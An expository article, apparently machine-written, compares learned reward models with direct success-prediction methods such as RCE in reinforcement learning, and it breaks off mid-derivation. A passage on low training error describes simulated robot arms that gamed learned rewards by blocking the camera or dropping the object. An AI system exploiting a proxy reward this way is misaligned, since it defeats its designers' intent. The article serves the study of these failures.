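# Learned reward models versus direct learning of success predictions in reinforcement learning

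## Rewards, values and tasks defined by examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step, usually from a formula that an engineer wrote by hand. For many tasks, nobody has a good formula. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) gives the examples of a clean room and a door that is sufficiently shut, which a person can recognise at a glance but would struggle to define in code.

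An alternative is to give the agent examples of the finished task. A two-stage method learns a reward function from those examples and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on it. A direct method uses the examples and the agent's recorded experience to train a predictor of future success, without learning a reward function. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) argued that the direct method is simpler and less biased.

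### States, rewards and values

A robot arm has to open a drawer. At each time step, the arm and its surroundings are in some state s, described here by the joint angles and the drawer's position. The agent takes an action a, which is a command to the motors, and the world moves to a next state s′. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step, and the simplest choice for this task is 1 whenever the drawer is open and 0 otherwise.

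Rewards in the near future usually count for more than distant ones. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, the time scale over which future rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

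The value function of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from a given state if it follows that policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same expectation with the first action fixed: take a now, then follow π. It is the more useful of the two for control, because comparing Q^π(s, a) across actions shows directly which one to prefer. It also obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

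Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π picks there. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. As Chen and colleagues note, only one function satisfies this equation for every state and action, so an algorithm that finds such a function has found the Q-function. For the best possible policy, the equation is the same except that a maximum over a′ replaces the average.

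Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 for stepping from the last cell into the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the correct move is worth 1 in the last cell, 0.9 in the middle one and 0.81 in the first. With γ = 0, only the final step has any value. With γ = 1, both moves from the middle cell are worth 1 because the agent can always turn round and still reach the goal, so the Q-function can't be used to choose between them.

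### Learning values from recorded steps

An agent rarely knows the probabilities in the Bellman equation, so it has to estimate values from experience. Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns from many complete runs of the task, but the averages are noisy and every update has to wait for a run to finish. The usual alternative, bootstrapping, uses a single transition to move the estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the next step. In Murphy's corridor, with all estimates starting at zero, the first successful run raises only the last cell's value, to 1. The second run raises the middle cell's value to 0.9 and the third raises the first cell's to 0.81, so the reward's effect reaches one cell further back with each run.

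Bootstrapping also lets an agent learn about one policy from the behaviour of another, which is called off-policy learning. Q-learning, the standard example, uses the best next action in its target, regardless of what the agent did next. The transitions can therefore come from older versions of the policy or from another system's logs, and the agent normally stores them in a replay buffer. Offline learning is the stricter case in which the dataset is fixed and the agent collects nothing new. For example, a robot arm learning off-policy to open a drawer can reuse this morning's attempts alongside its current ones. If it has to learn offline from last year's logs, and nobody in those logs ever pulled the handle, it has little information about how to open the drawer.

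Bootstrapping spreads errors, because a wrong prediction for a late state becomes part of the target for the state before it, and so on back to the start. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared one-step and n-step versions of the same offline Q-learning algorithm on long tasks. The one-step version accumulated large errors in its Q-function, and tuning its settings did not fix the problem. Learning can even diverge when an algorithm combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and an approximate value function such as a neural network. Murphy reproduces a classic example with seven states and no rewards, in which the correct value of every state is zero but the learned parameters grow without limit.

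A common remedy is the n-step return, a target that adds up n recorded rewards before it falls back on a prediction:

G = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

An n-step target cuts the number of bootstraps between the start and the goal by a factor of n. With off-policy data it introduces a different error, because the intermediate rewards depend on the logged policy's actions. Suppose the arm once took a good grip on the handle and then made no progress for three steps. A four-step target lowers the estimated value of the grip because of that delay. Ghanem and Ghogho (2026), in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a deterministic environment this underestimate equals the discounted sum of the amounts by which the intervening logged actions fall short of the best ones, averaged over the logs, so it never shrinks as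 n grows. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes the difficulty as uncertainty about which policy the learned value represents. The problem is relevant to direct methods too, because Eysenbach and colleagues found that n-step returns significantly improved theirs.

### Discounted occupancy and the probability of success

Discounting can apply to states as well as to rewards. The discounted state occupancy of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later visits counting less:

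d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. When states are continuous, as joint angles are, the shares become a probability density. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) describes the occupancy as the distribution of the final state in a run that has the same chance of stopping at every step.

Occupancy and value contain the same information about a policy. The average of any function under the occupancy equals 1 − γ times its expected discounted sum, an identity that *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) gives for transitions. If the function is the reward, this average is (1 − γ)V. If it is the probability that a state counts as solved, the average is the discounted success probability, which Eysenbach and colleagues aim to maximise. Their problem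 therefore has a reward function in principle, the probability that the current state solves the task, but that probability is unknown.

The discounted success probability is lower when the drawer takes longer to open or stays open only briefly, so it can be well below the chance of ever opening the drawer. If γ = 0.99 and the arm is certain to open the drawer after 50 steps, the discounted success probability at the start is 0.99^50, or about 0.6, when the drawer then stays open. It is only about 0.006 when the drawer slides shut one step later.

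### Three kinds of data

A person who wants to teach the drawer task without writing a reward can supply quite different things.

Success examples are states in which the task is already solved, such as a drawer standing open, with no record of how it was opened. Eysenbach and colleagues supplied 200 of them for their simulated drawer task. The person providing the examples can open the drawer by hand, or use two arms even if the robot has one. Eysenbach points out that they can even be bad at the task, provided they can later pick out the few moments when it was done. Learning from success examples alone is called example-based control. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) classes it as a harder form of imitation learning, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues distinguish the two because their objective is to reach success, not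 to copy an expert.

A demonstration records the whole task, such as a robot arm reaching for a drawer handle, gripping it and pulling, usually with the motor command at every step. It contains far more information than an example of a successful outcome, but it is harder to collect because someone has to be able to control the arm well enough to open the drawer.

Trajectories can also be labelled by outcome. The arm makes a hundred attempts, and somebody marks each as "opened" or "did not open". Such data include failures, which success examples and demonstrations normally lack. Eysenbach observes that standard supervised learning would be enough to predict success from data on which states and actions led to success and which to failure. However, the resulting predictor would estimate the chance of success under the policies that made those attempts, which is lower than it would be under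 a better policy.

Success examples leave the agent's own transitions unlabelled, where labels matter most. The agent has the 200 pictures of an open drawer and a large store of its own transitions, but nothing in that store marks whether a given movement was a step towards success or away from it. A learned reward model and a direct success predictor both have to infer this.

### What a classifier's odds measure

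Both routes fill it with the same statistical tool. Suppose there are two collections of states, one drawn from a density p and the other from a density q, and no formula for either. Label the first collection 1 and the second 0, and train a classifier C to tell them apart. If the collections are equally large and the classifier is as good as it can be, its output for a state x is

C(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

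Then 1 − C(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), and dividing one by the other leaves

C(x) / (1 − C(x)) = p(x) / q(x)

The left-hand side is the classifier's odds. If the classifier gives a state a 0.9 probability of belonging to the first collection, the odds are 9, so the state is nine times as dense under p as under q. The classifier gives this ratio without estimating either density separately.

In the drawer example, let p be the density of the success examples and q the density of states in the background data. If the success examples come from the same background, then by Bayes' rule p(x)/q(x) is proportional to the probability that state x solves the task. A two-stage method can turn this comparison into a reward. RCE (recursive classification of examples), the direct method from 2021, compares state-action pairs that later lead to success with pairs in general, and calculates the discounted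 success probability from the odds.

The identity is exact only for an ideal classifier. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara, 2026), which applies it to particle physics, lists three practical requirements: a correction when the two collections differ in size, checks on the classifier's calibration, and a reference density q that is nonzero wherever p is nonzero. The correction is simple, and *E-valuator* (2025) makes it by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the class proportions. With 200 success examples and 20,000 logged states, the uncorrected odds are a hundred times too small. Calibration is harder because small errors have large effects when the classifier is nearly certain. An output of 0.99 gives odds of 99 and 0.999 gives 999, so an error of less than 0.01 can change the estimated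 ratio about tenfold.

### The two pipelines and the claim of 2021

Given success examples, the two routes run as follows.

| | Two-stage method | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Success examples and recorded transitions | Success examples and recorded transitions |
| What training fits | A reward model, often a classifier of success examples against other states; then a Q-function for that reward and a policy that maximises it | A predictor of discounted future success, which does the work of a Q-function, and a policy that maximises it |
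| What comes out | A policy, and a reward model that can score states on its own | A policy, and a predictor of its future success |

Some two-stage methods train the reward model once and freeze it. Others alternate, updating the reward model as the policy improves.

In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that their end-to-end approach, RCE, "removes potential biases in learning a separate reward function", has fewer hyperparameters (settings that a person must choose before training) and leaves less code to debug. Eysenbach names two settings that are no longer needed: how often to update the reward function and how strongly to regularise it to prevent overfitting. "Biases" here probably means systematic errors in the learned reward that carry over into the policy, which are separate from the error introduced by bootstrapping. RCE also learned image-based reaching tasks faster than its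 rivals, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because it "cuts out the middleman" by not learning a separate reward function.

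## Learning a reward from success examples, then optimising it

The middleman in the two-stage method is usually a classifier. For the drawer task, the method draws a batch of success examples and an equal number of states that the arm has visited. It trains a network D to output 1 for the first batch and 0 for the second, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

L = −E_success[log D(s)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(s))]

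The method then converts D's output for each visited state into a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on that reward for a while. The arm acts with the new policy, the method adds the newly visited states to the second collection, and the loop repeats. A method that freezes its classifier runs this loop only once.

### From a classifier's output to a reward

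Three conversion formulas are common. For a D that is close to 1 on success-like states, they give these rewards:

| D(s) | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank states in the same order, but their rewards differ in sign, which matters because rewards add up over time. The reward at every step is negative under log D and positive under −log(1 − D). *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the sign alone can make an agent end an episode early when rewards are negative, or prolong it when they are positive. The third formula, the logarithm of the classifier's odds, can take either sign.

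Taking logarithms also changes the agent's objective. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, treat the log-probability of success in a state as its reward. A sum of log-probabilities is the log of a product, so the agent maximises the chance that the task is solved at every step. For a drawer that only has to open once, they derive a different recursion:

Q(s, a) = log( p + (1 − p) E[e^V(s′)] )

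Here p is the probability that the task is solved now, and V(s′) is the log-probability that it is solved at some point from the next state on. The two objectives were compared on a simulated runner that had to reach a target, with success probabilities written by hand. The runner's average distance to the target was almost the same under both, but its closest approach was 0.97 under the "at least once" objective and 2.01 under the "every step" objective.

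### Where the negatives come from

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, takes its negative examples from the current policy and retrains the classifier in every round. They compared it with a classifier that was trained once on success examples and states visited by a randomly moving agent, then frozen. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With the frozen classifier, the robot ended 2.71 metres from the goal on average, so it had hardly moved. With VICE, it ended 0.64 metres away. The frozen classifier also failed at pushing an object to a target from camera images, though it did reasonably well in a small maze.

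The likely reason is that a frozen classifier's negative examples come only from a random agent. A better policy reaches states unlike both those negatives and the success examples. D's output there is more or less arbitrary, and reinforcement learning steers the policy towards states where it happens to be high. Retraining removes these spuriously high outputs, because states that the agent visits often soon become negatives.

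Collecting fresh states for every round requires a lot of interaction with the environment. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL, an earlier imitation method with the same loop, could learn from as few as 200 recorded expert steps but needed up to 25 million steps of the agent's own experience. Their method, DAC (discriminator-actor-critic), draws its negatives from the replay buffer and reduced the experience the agent needed by a factor of 10 on average. The buffer mixes states from all earlier policies, so the negatives no longer match the current policy's behaviour. An exact correction would reweight each transition by its probability under the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues left out the weights because they are hard to estimate, and found that DAC worked well without them. DAC also learns a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. Earlier methods had implicitly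 set this reward to zero.

A robot that can't collect new data needs a reward model that stays fixed after training. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning), which trains a classifier once on a fixed dataset, uses it to label every stored step with a reward, and then runs offline reinforcement learning. Because a classifier can memorise its training data, ORIL trains it on half of the unlabelled trajectories and then uses it to label all of them.

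The other two methods in this family are AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which restricts the form of the classifier so that its reward can be reused elsewhere, and PURL (positive-unlabelled reward learning), which changes the loss.

| Method | Positives in the original work | Compared with | Loss | Retrained or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Demonstrations | Current policy | Cross-entropy, with a structured classifier | Retrained |
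| VICE | Success examples | Current policy | Cross-entropy, with a structured classifier | Retrained |
| DAC | Demonstrations | Replay buffer | Cross-entropy, with a penalty against overfitting | Retrained |
| PURL | Demonstrations or reward-labelled states | Replay buffer | Positive-unlabelled | Retrained |
| ORIL | Demonstrations | Fixed dataset | Positive-unlabelled | Frozen |

Four of the five methods were originally developed for demonstrations or reward labels, but the classifier step works the same way when the positives are success examples. For all five, interpreting the classifier's odds as a success probability requires an assumption about how often the person who supplied the examples visited each state. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that earlier work makes this assumption without stating it.

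### When the agent's successes count as failures

Once the arm begins to open the drawer, open-drawer states enter the second collection with the label 0, even though they look just like the success examples. If a fraction η of the agent's states are successes like these, an ideal classifier trained on equal-sized batches from the two collections outputs 1/(1 + η) for an open drawer. That is 0.91 when η is 10% and 0.53 when it is 90%, so the reward for the same open drawer falls as the arm gets better at opening it.

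An ideal classifier would still rank open drawers above closed ones, but a real network that can no longer separate the collections by whether the drawer is open may use something irrelevant, such as the lighting. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) tracked the scores of an ordinary classifier on a simulated lifting task. It kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on, but its scores for other demonstrations of the same quality fell as training continued.

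Their remedy is to treat the agent's states as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures in unknown places. Write R¹(P) for the average loss on the positives when their label is 1, R⁰(P) for the loss on the same positives when their label is 0, and R⁰(U) for the loss on the unlabelled states when their label is 0. The aim is to minimise ηR¹(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N), where N is the set of true failures. Nobody has that set, but a fraction η of the unlabelled states are successes and the rest are failures, so

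R⁰(U) = ηR⁰(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N)

Solving for the last term and substituting it gives a loss that needs only positives and unlabelled data:

R = ηR¹(P) + R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P)

The subtraction cancels the penalty for recognising the agent's own successes. It also creates a new problem, because a large network can memorise the positives and make R⁰(P) enormous, which drives the total loss far below zero. Xu and Denil therefore put a floor under the part that stands for the failures:

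R = ηR¹(P) + max(−β, R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P))

with β a small non-negative tolerance. With this loss, the classifier in the lifting task kept recognising both sets of demonstrations, and the policy came close to the expert's performance.

The correction depends on η, which is unknown and should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept it constant, which they acknowledge is not strictly correct. In the lifting task, the classifier labelled everything a failure when η was low and a success when it was high, and 0.5 worked best.

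Żołna and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much the loss matters. About a quarter of the episodes in their robot datasets were successful, but only one in sixteen of those became a demonstration, so most of the successes were in the unlabelled set. They compared four rewards with the same offline algorithm:

| Reward | Slide task | Stack-banana task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels: 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
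| Classifier with ordinary loss | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier with positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

A classifier that had completely memorised its data would output the fixed labels. Most of the gain on the slide task came from using a classifier that generalises at all, and the corrected loss added less.

### Flat rewards and MURAL

A classifier can be right about every state the agent has visited and still give it no useful reward. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze whose start and goal are in opposite corners. Every state the agent visits early on is a failure, so a well-trained classifier scores all of them near zero, and no direction looks better than any other. Smoothing the classifier with standard regularisation causes a different problem. States just across a wall from the goal receive a high reward because they are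 close to it on the map, so the agent gets stuck there.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a parallel result for language models trained by policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. A reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can still make training arbitrarily slow if its scores barely differ among the outputs the language model is likely to produce. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold.

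MURAL replaces the ordinary classifier with one that stays uncertain about unfamiliar states, using a technique called conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML). To score a state s, CNML adds s to the training data with the label 1, retrains the classifier, and records the probability p₁ that it now gives to that label. It then does the same with the label 0 and records p₀. The reward is

r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

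The reward is low if s resembles many known failures, because the classifier can't easily fit the label 1. The reward is about one half if s resembles nothing in the data, because the classifier fits either label equally well.

The reward has a simple form when every state has its own parameter. Suppose s appears G times among the success examples and the agent has visited it N times. Then p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1) and p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1), so

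r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

MURAL gives a state outside the success examples a reward of 0.5 before any visits, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98, whereas an ordinary classifier would give it 0 from the first visit. If states share no parameters, MURAL only rewards novelty. With a neural network, similar states share parameters, so unvisited states that resemble the success examples keep a higher reward and exploration tends towards the goal.

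Retraining a classifier twice for every state is slow. According to Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), an article based on the MURAL work, plain CNML took about four hours per 1,000 time steps, or more than a month to train one agent. MURAL uses meta-learning to find starting parameters from which a single gradient step approximates the retraining, which is about 400 times faster. Li and colleagues found that MURAL learned faster than VICE on two mazes and five robot tasks, all simulated. In the task with a robotic hand, they gave the classifier only the object's position, so they had already partly decided which information mattered.

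MURAL doesn't solve the positive-unlabelled problem. By the formula above, a success state with G = 10 and N = 10 has a reward of 0.5, the same as an unvisited state. Li and colleagues train on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which limits the decline in reward at success states but doesn't remove its cause.

### Low error and a bad policy

Suppose a classifier is correct except when the gripper hides the drawer from the camera, and such states make up 0.1% of its training data. Its average error on that data is then at most 0.001, but a policy that holds the gripper in front of the camera can collect nearly the maximum learned reward without opening the drawer. The training error doesn't reveal this problem because it is an average over the training data, where the states this policy mostly visits are rare.

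Xu and Denil saw this happen in simulation with reward models fitted to numerical rewards. In a stacking task, the arm learned to block the camera's view of all the objects. In the lifting task, it dropped the object and kept receiving a high reward because the gripper was out of view. They reduced the problem with a second classifier, trained with the positive-unlabelled loss to recognise states that resemble the reward model's training data. They set the reward to zero in any state this classifier rejected.

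Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, quantify the risk. Take a base policy, such as the one that produced the training data, and let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the states and actions that it visits. A reward model that predicts well on such data has a high ρ. Now optimise a new policy. Let Δ_learned and Δ_true be its improvements over the base policy under each reward, measured in that reward's standard deviations under the base policy. Then

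Δ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ Δ_learned − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ]

The term χ² measures distribution shift. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits a state-action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus one. The theorem requires that the base policy at least sometimes visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

With ρ = 0.9, if the new policy keeps only half of the base policy's behaviour, in the same proportions, χ² is 1 and the penalty is 0.44. An improvement of more than 0.44 standard deviations in the learned reward then guarantees an improvement in the true reward. If the new policy keeps only 1% of the base policy's behaviour, χ² is 99 and the penalty is 4.3. Raising ρ to 0.99 lowers this penalty only to 1.4. The bound is a worst case, so a policy whose learned improvement is smaller than the penalty may still be good, but a low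 error on the training data can't show that it is.

In all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated settings, optimising the proxy reward without regularisation left the true reward below that of the base policy. Four of the proxies were hand-written. The fifth was a learned reward model for a language model, with a larger reward model serving as the true reward. In that setting, optimising without regularisation lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while adding a penalty on χ² divergence from the base policy raised it to 16.9. VICE and DAC instead limit the distribution shift by updating the reward model's training data as the policy changes, but the reward then keeps changing while the agent learns.

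### The case for a separate reward

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue for separating what an agent should achieve from how it achieves it. People then don't have to comment on every action or work out which action led to a good result. Developers can check the reward and the policy separately, and use a better reinforcement learning algorithm with the same reward. Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

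The two-stage method asks no less of the people giving feedback than RCE, the direct method, which uses the same success examples and also needs no comments on individual actions. A reward model has the advantages that it can be checked separately and that the algorithm optimising it can be replaced, but both depend on the reward having a meaning of its own. A continually retrained classifier only partly meets that condition, since its output depends on the policy it was trained against. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's classifier ends up at 0.5 for every state and action once imitation is perfect, which leaves nothing to inspect. A frozen classifier has a fixed meaning, but that version failed on two of VICE's three tasks.

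Inspecting the learned reward has had some success on small problems. Li and colleagues plotted MURAL's reward at several heights in a simulated pick-and-place task and saw it rise gradually towards the goal, whereas the reward from an ordinary classifier changed abruptly. Xu and Denil's frame-by-frame plots showed the reward staying high after the arm had dropped the object. But they already had the misbehaving policy to look at, and finding the error beforehand would have meant guessing which states to check.

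Fu, Luo and Levine base their argument for reusing learned rewards on the fact that many rewards lead to the same behaviour. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so we can't tell from demonstrations which version the expert had in mind. These versions can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. A learned reward might favour moving the arm left because that used to open the drawer. If someone mounts the drawer the other way round, the same reward favours pushing it shut.

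AIRL therefore builds the classifier from separate parts:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h absorbs the added terms, and g is the reward to keep. Fu, Luo and Levine prove that if g depends only on the state and yields the best policy in one environment, it also does so under any other dynamics. The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that a chain of states links any two states in the original environment, with each neighbouring pair in the chain reachable in one step from a common state. Recovering the true reward up to a constant also requires deterministic dynamics. Conversely, a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state, a result that *f-IRL* (2020) restates for its own method.

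Their experiments partly support the theory. They learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the old reward. The reward transferred, but the new policy scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59. On a standard running task where nothing changed, restricting the reward to states cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892. Three years later, *oIRL* (2020) still described learned rewards as generally "heavily entangled" with the dynamics of their environment.

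The features that make a learned reward easy to optimise also make it harder to reuse. A classifier that detects whether a drawer is open seems well suited to reuse, since the answer doesn't depend on which arm opened it. But MURAL's reward depends on where one particular agent has already been, and VICE's depends on what its current policy does. Fu, Luo and Levine make the same point about rewards with added terms, which can speed up learning in the original environment and then mislead the agent in a new one.

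Keeping the success examples is a simpler way to transfer a task than reusing a learned reward model. If the arm or the drawer's mounting changes, a direct method can train a new predictor from the same 200 examples of open drawers and some new transitions. Reusing the reward model would save only refitting the classifier. The argument for reuse is stronger when the examples are no longer available, or when the reward came from demonstrations whose movements the new robot can't copy.

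## Predicting future success by recursive classification

In a two-stage method, the classifier scores how closely a state resembles the finished task. RCE instead trains a classifier to predict whether the current state and action will lead to success later. When a robot arm has just gripped the handle of a closed drawer to open it, an ideal two-stage classifier gives a low score, while an ideal RCE classifier gives a high one. The policy can use RCE's classifier directly to choose actions because the classifier's output already accounts for what happens later.

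The arm's recorded steps have no outcome labels, so RCE has to infer them. Eysenbach explains that a success example solves the task by definition, and that if the next state is likely to lead to success, the current one probably is too. The classifier's prediction for the next state can therefore serve as a label for the current step. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the labels and weights that make this exact.

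### The quantity to predict

Let p_now(s) be the probability that state s solves the task. In the simplest case, it is 1 for an open drawer and 0 for a closed one. The discounted success probability of taking action a in state s, and following the policy π afterwards, is

F(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ p_now(s₀) + γ p_now(s₁) + γ² p_now(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The factor 1 − γ keeps F between 0 and 1. It equals 1 only if the current state and every later one are certain to solve the task. Separating the current state from the later ones gives a recursion:

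F(s, a) = (1 − γ) p_now(s) + γ E[ F(s′, a′) ]

Consider a chain of three states with γ = 0.9. State A leads to B, B leads to G, and G leads back to itself. Only G solves the task. Each state has one action, so F depends on the state alone. At G, the recursion gives F = 0.1 + 0.9F, so F = 1. At B, F = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and at A, F = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

### A classifier whose odds equal F

RCE estimates F with a classifier C(s, a) whose positive examples are state-action pairs that later lead to success. Its negative examples are pairs drawn from the recorded transitions regardless of outcome, so some of them also lead to success.

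Let m be the overall probability that a recorded pair leads to success. If each collection is a probability distribution, and the positives have weight m and the negatives weight 1, the ideal classifier's odds are

C / (1 − C) = m · p(s, a | success later) / p(s, a) = F(s, a)

The last equality is Bayes' rule. Solving for the output gives C = F/(1 + F). Since F can't exceed 1, an ideal output can't exceed 0.5, and 0.5 means certain and permanent success.

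| State | Discounted success probability F | Ideal classifier output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.4475 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4737 |
| G | 1 | 0.5 |

### From an impossible loss to a computable one

To fit this classifier by maximum likelihood, we would maximise

J = m E_positives[ log C(s, a) ] + E_all[ log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

The average over all pairs is easy to estimate from the replay buffer, but the average over positives is hard to estimate because nobody knows which recorded pairs lead to success. Eysenbach and colleagues solve this problem in three steps.

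They begin by factoring the distribution of positives. Bayes' rule gives m · p(s, a | success later) = F(s, a) p(s, a), so an average over positives becomes a weighted average over all pairs:

J = E_all[ F(s, a) log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

Every recorded pair now counts as a positive with weight F and as a negative with weight 1. The unknown m has disappeared, but F is still unknown.

The next step is to replace F with the right-hand side of its recursion, which separates success now from success later:

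J = (1 − γ) E_all[ p_now(s) log C(s, a) ] + E_all[ γ E[F(s′, a′)] log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

The classifier can supply F(s′, a′), since its odds at the next step are an estimate of it. Write w for these odds:

w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

That leaves p_now(s), which the success examples can replace. Let κ be the overall share of states that solve the task. If the person who supplied the examples came across each state as often as it occurs in the recorded transitions, Bayes' rule gives p_now(s) p(s) = κ p(s | success now). An average weighted by p_now is then κ times a plain average over success examples. The loss becomes

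J = (1 − γ) κ E_examples[ log C(s*, a) ] + E_transitions[ γw log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

Here s* is a success example. RCE can estimate everything in this expression except κ from the two datasets, and the main version of the loss sets κ to 1.

With γ = 0 and κ = 1, the expression reduces to the cross-entropy objective of an ordinary success classifier. RCE adds one term, γw log C, which passes predicted success back from each state to the one before it.

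### The algorithm

RCE repeats the following loop:

1. Run the current policy and add the new transitions to the replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of success examples and a batch of transitions (s, a, s′). Use the current policy to choose an action for each success example and a next action a′ for each transition.
3. Compute the odds w at each (s′, a′).
4. Train C towards 1 on the success examples, with weight 1 − γ, and towards y = γw/(1 + γw) on the recorded pairs, with weight 1 + γw.
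5. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher C.

Success examples don't include actions, so the policy has to choose them. The derivation requires actions from the average of all past policies, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that using the current policy worked at least as well.

The target y and its weight, 1 + γw, reproduce the transition terms of the loss. The coefficient on log C is (1 + γw)y = γw, and the coefficient on log(1 − C) is (1 + γw)(1 − y) = 1.

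The weights matter when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state with w = 1 and half the time to a state with w = 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct odds are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The two targets are 0.4737 and 0, with weights 1.9 and 1. Their weighted average corresponds to odds of 0.45. An unweighted average would correspond to odds of 0.31, which would make RCE undervalue risky actions.

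The released implementation, Google Research's *rce_agent.py*, closely resembles ordinary Q-learning. It computes w from a separate copy of the classifier, called a target network, and treats the resulting target as a constant during each update. It also trains two classifiers and uses the lower of their outputs, a common precaution against overestimated values. The policy maximises C rather than its odds, but the best action in any state is the same because the odds increase with C.

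### One update by hand

Take the three-state chain and suppose that the classifier already has its ideal outputs. An update should then leave them unchanged.

For the step from B to G, the output at G is 0.5, so w = 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the target is 0.9/1.9 = 0.4737. For the step from A to B, w = 0.4737/0.5263 = 0.9 and the target is 0.81/1.81 = 0.4475. Both targets match the table.

G has labels from both datasets. The recorded step from G back to itself has target 0.4737 and weight 1.9. Success examples have target 1, and with κ included in the loss their weight is 0.1 for each such step. The weighted average is

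(0.1 × 1 + 1.9 × 0.4737) / (0.1 + 1.9) = 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5

Without the examples, discounting would lower the output at G to 0.4737 after one update and continue to lower it with each further update. The examples have a small weight that exactly offsets this decrease.

If the classifier starts with odds of zero everywhere, success spreads backwards through the chain:

| Full pass over the data | Odds at A | Odds at B | Odds at G |
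|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.271 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In Murphy's corridor, the last cell reached its final value after the first successful run. Here, G's odds take 22 passes to exceed 0.9, and would take 230 with γ = 0.99. Learning is slow because F is defined to count every future step spent in G. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward of 0.1 for each step in G would be just as slow.

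Eysenbach and colleagues plotted the same kind of spread in a two-dimensional navigation task. The classifier's predictions were almost uniform at first but later became much higher near the success examples than elsewhere.

### The implicit reward

Substituting the classifier's odds for F in the recursion gives a Bellman equation for RCE:

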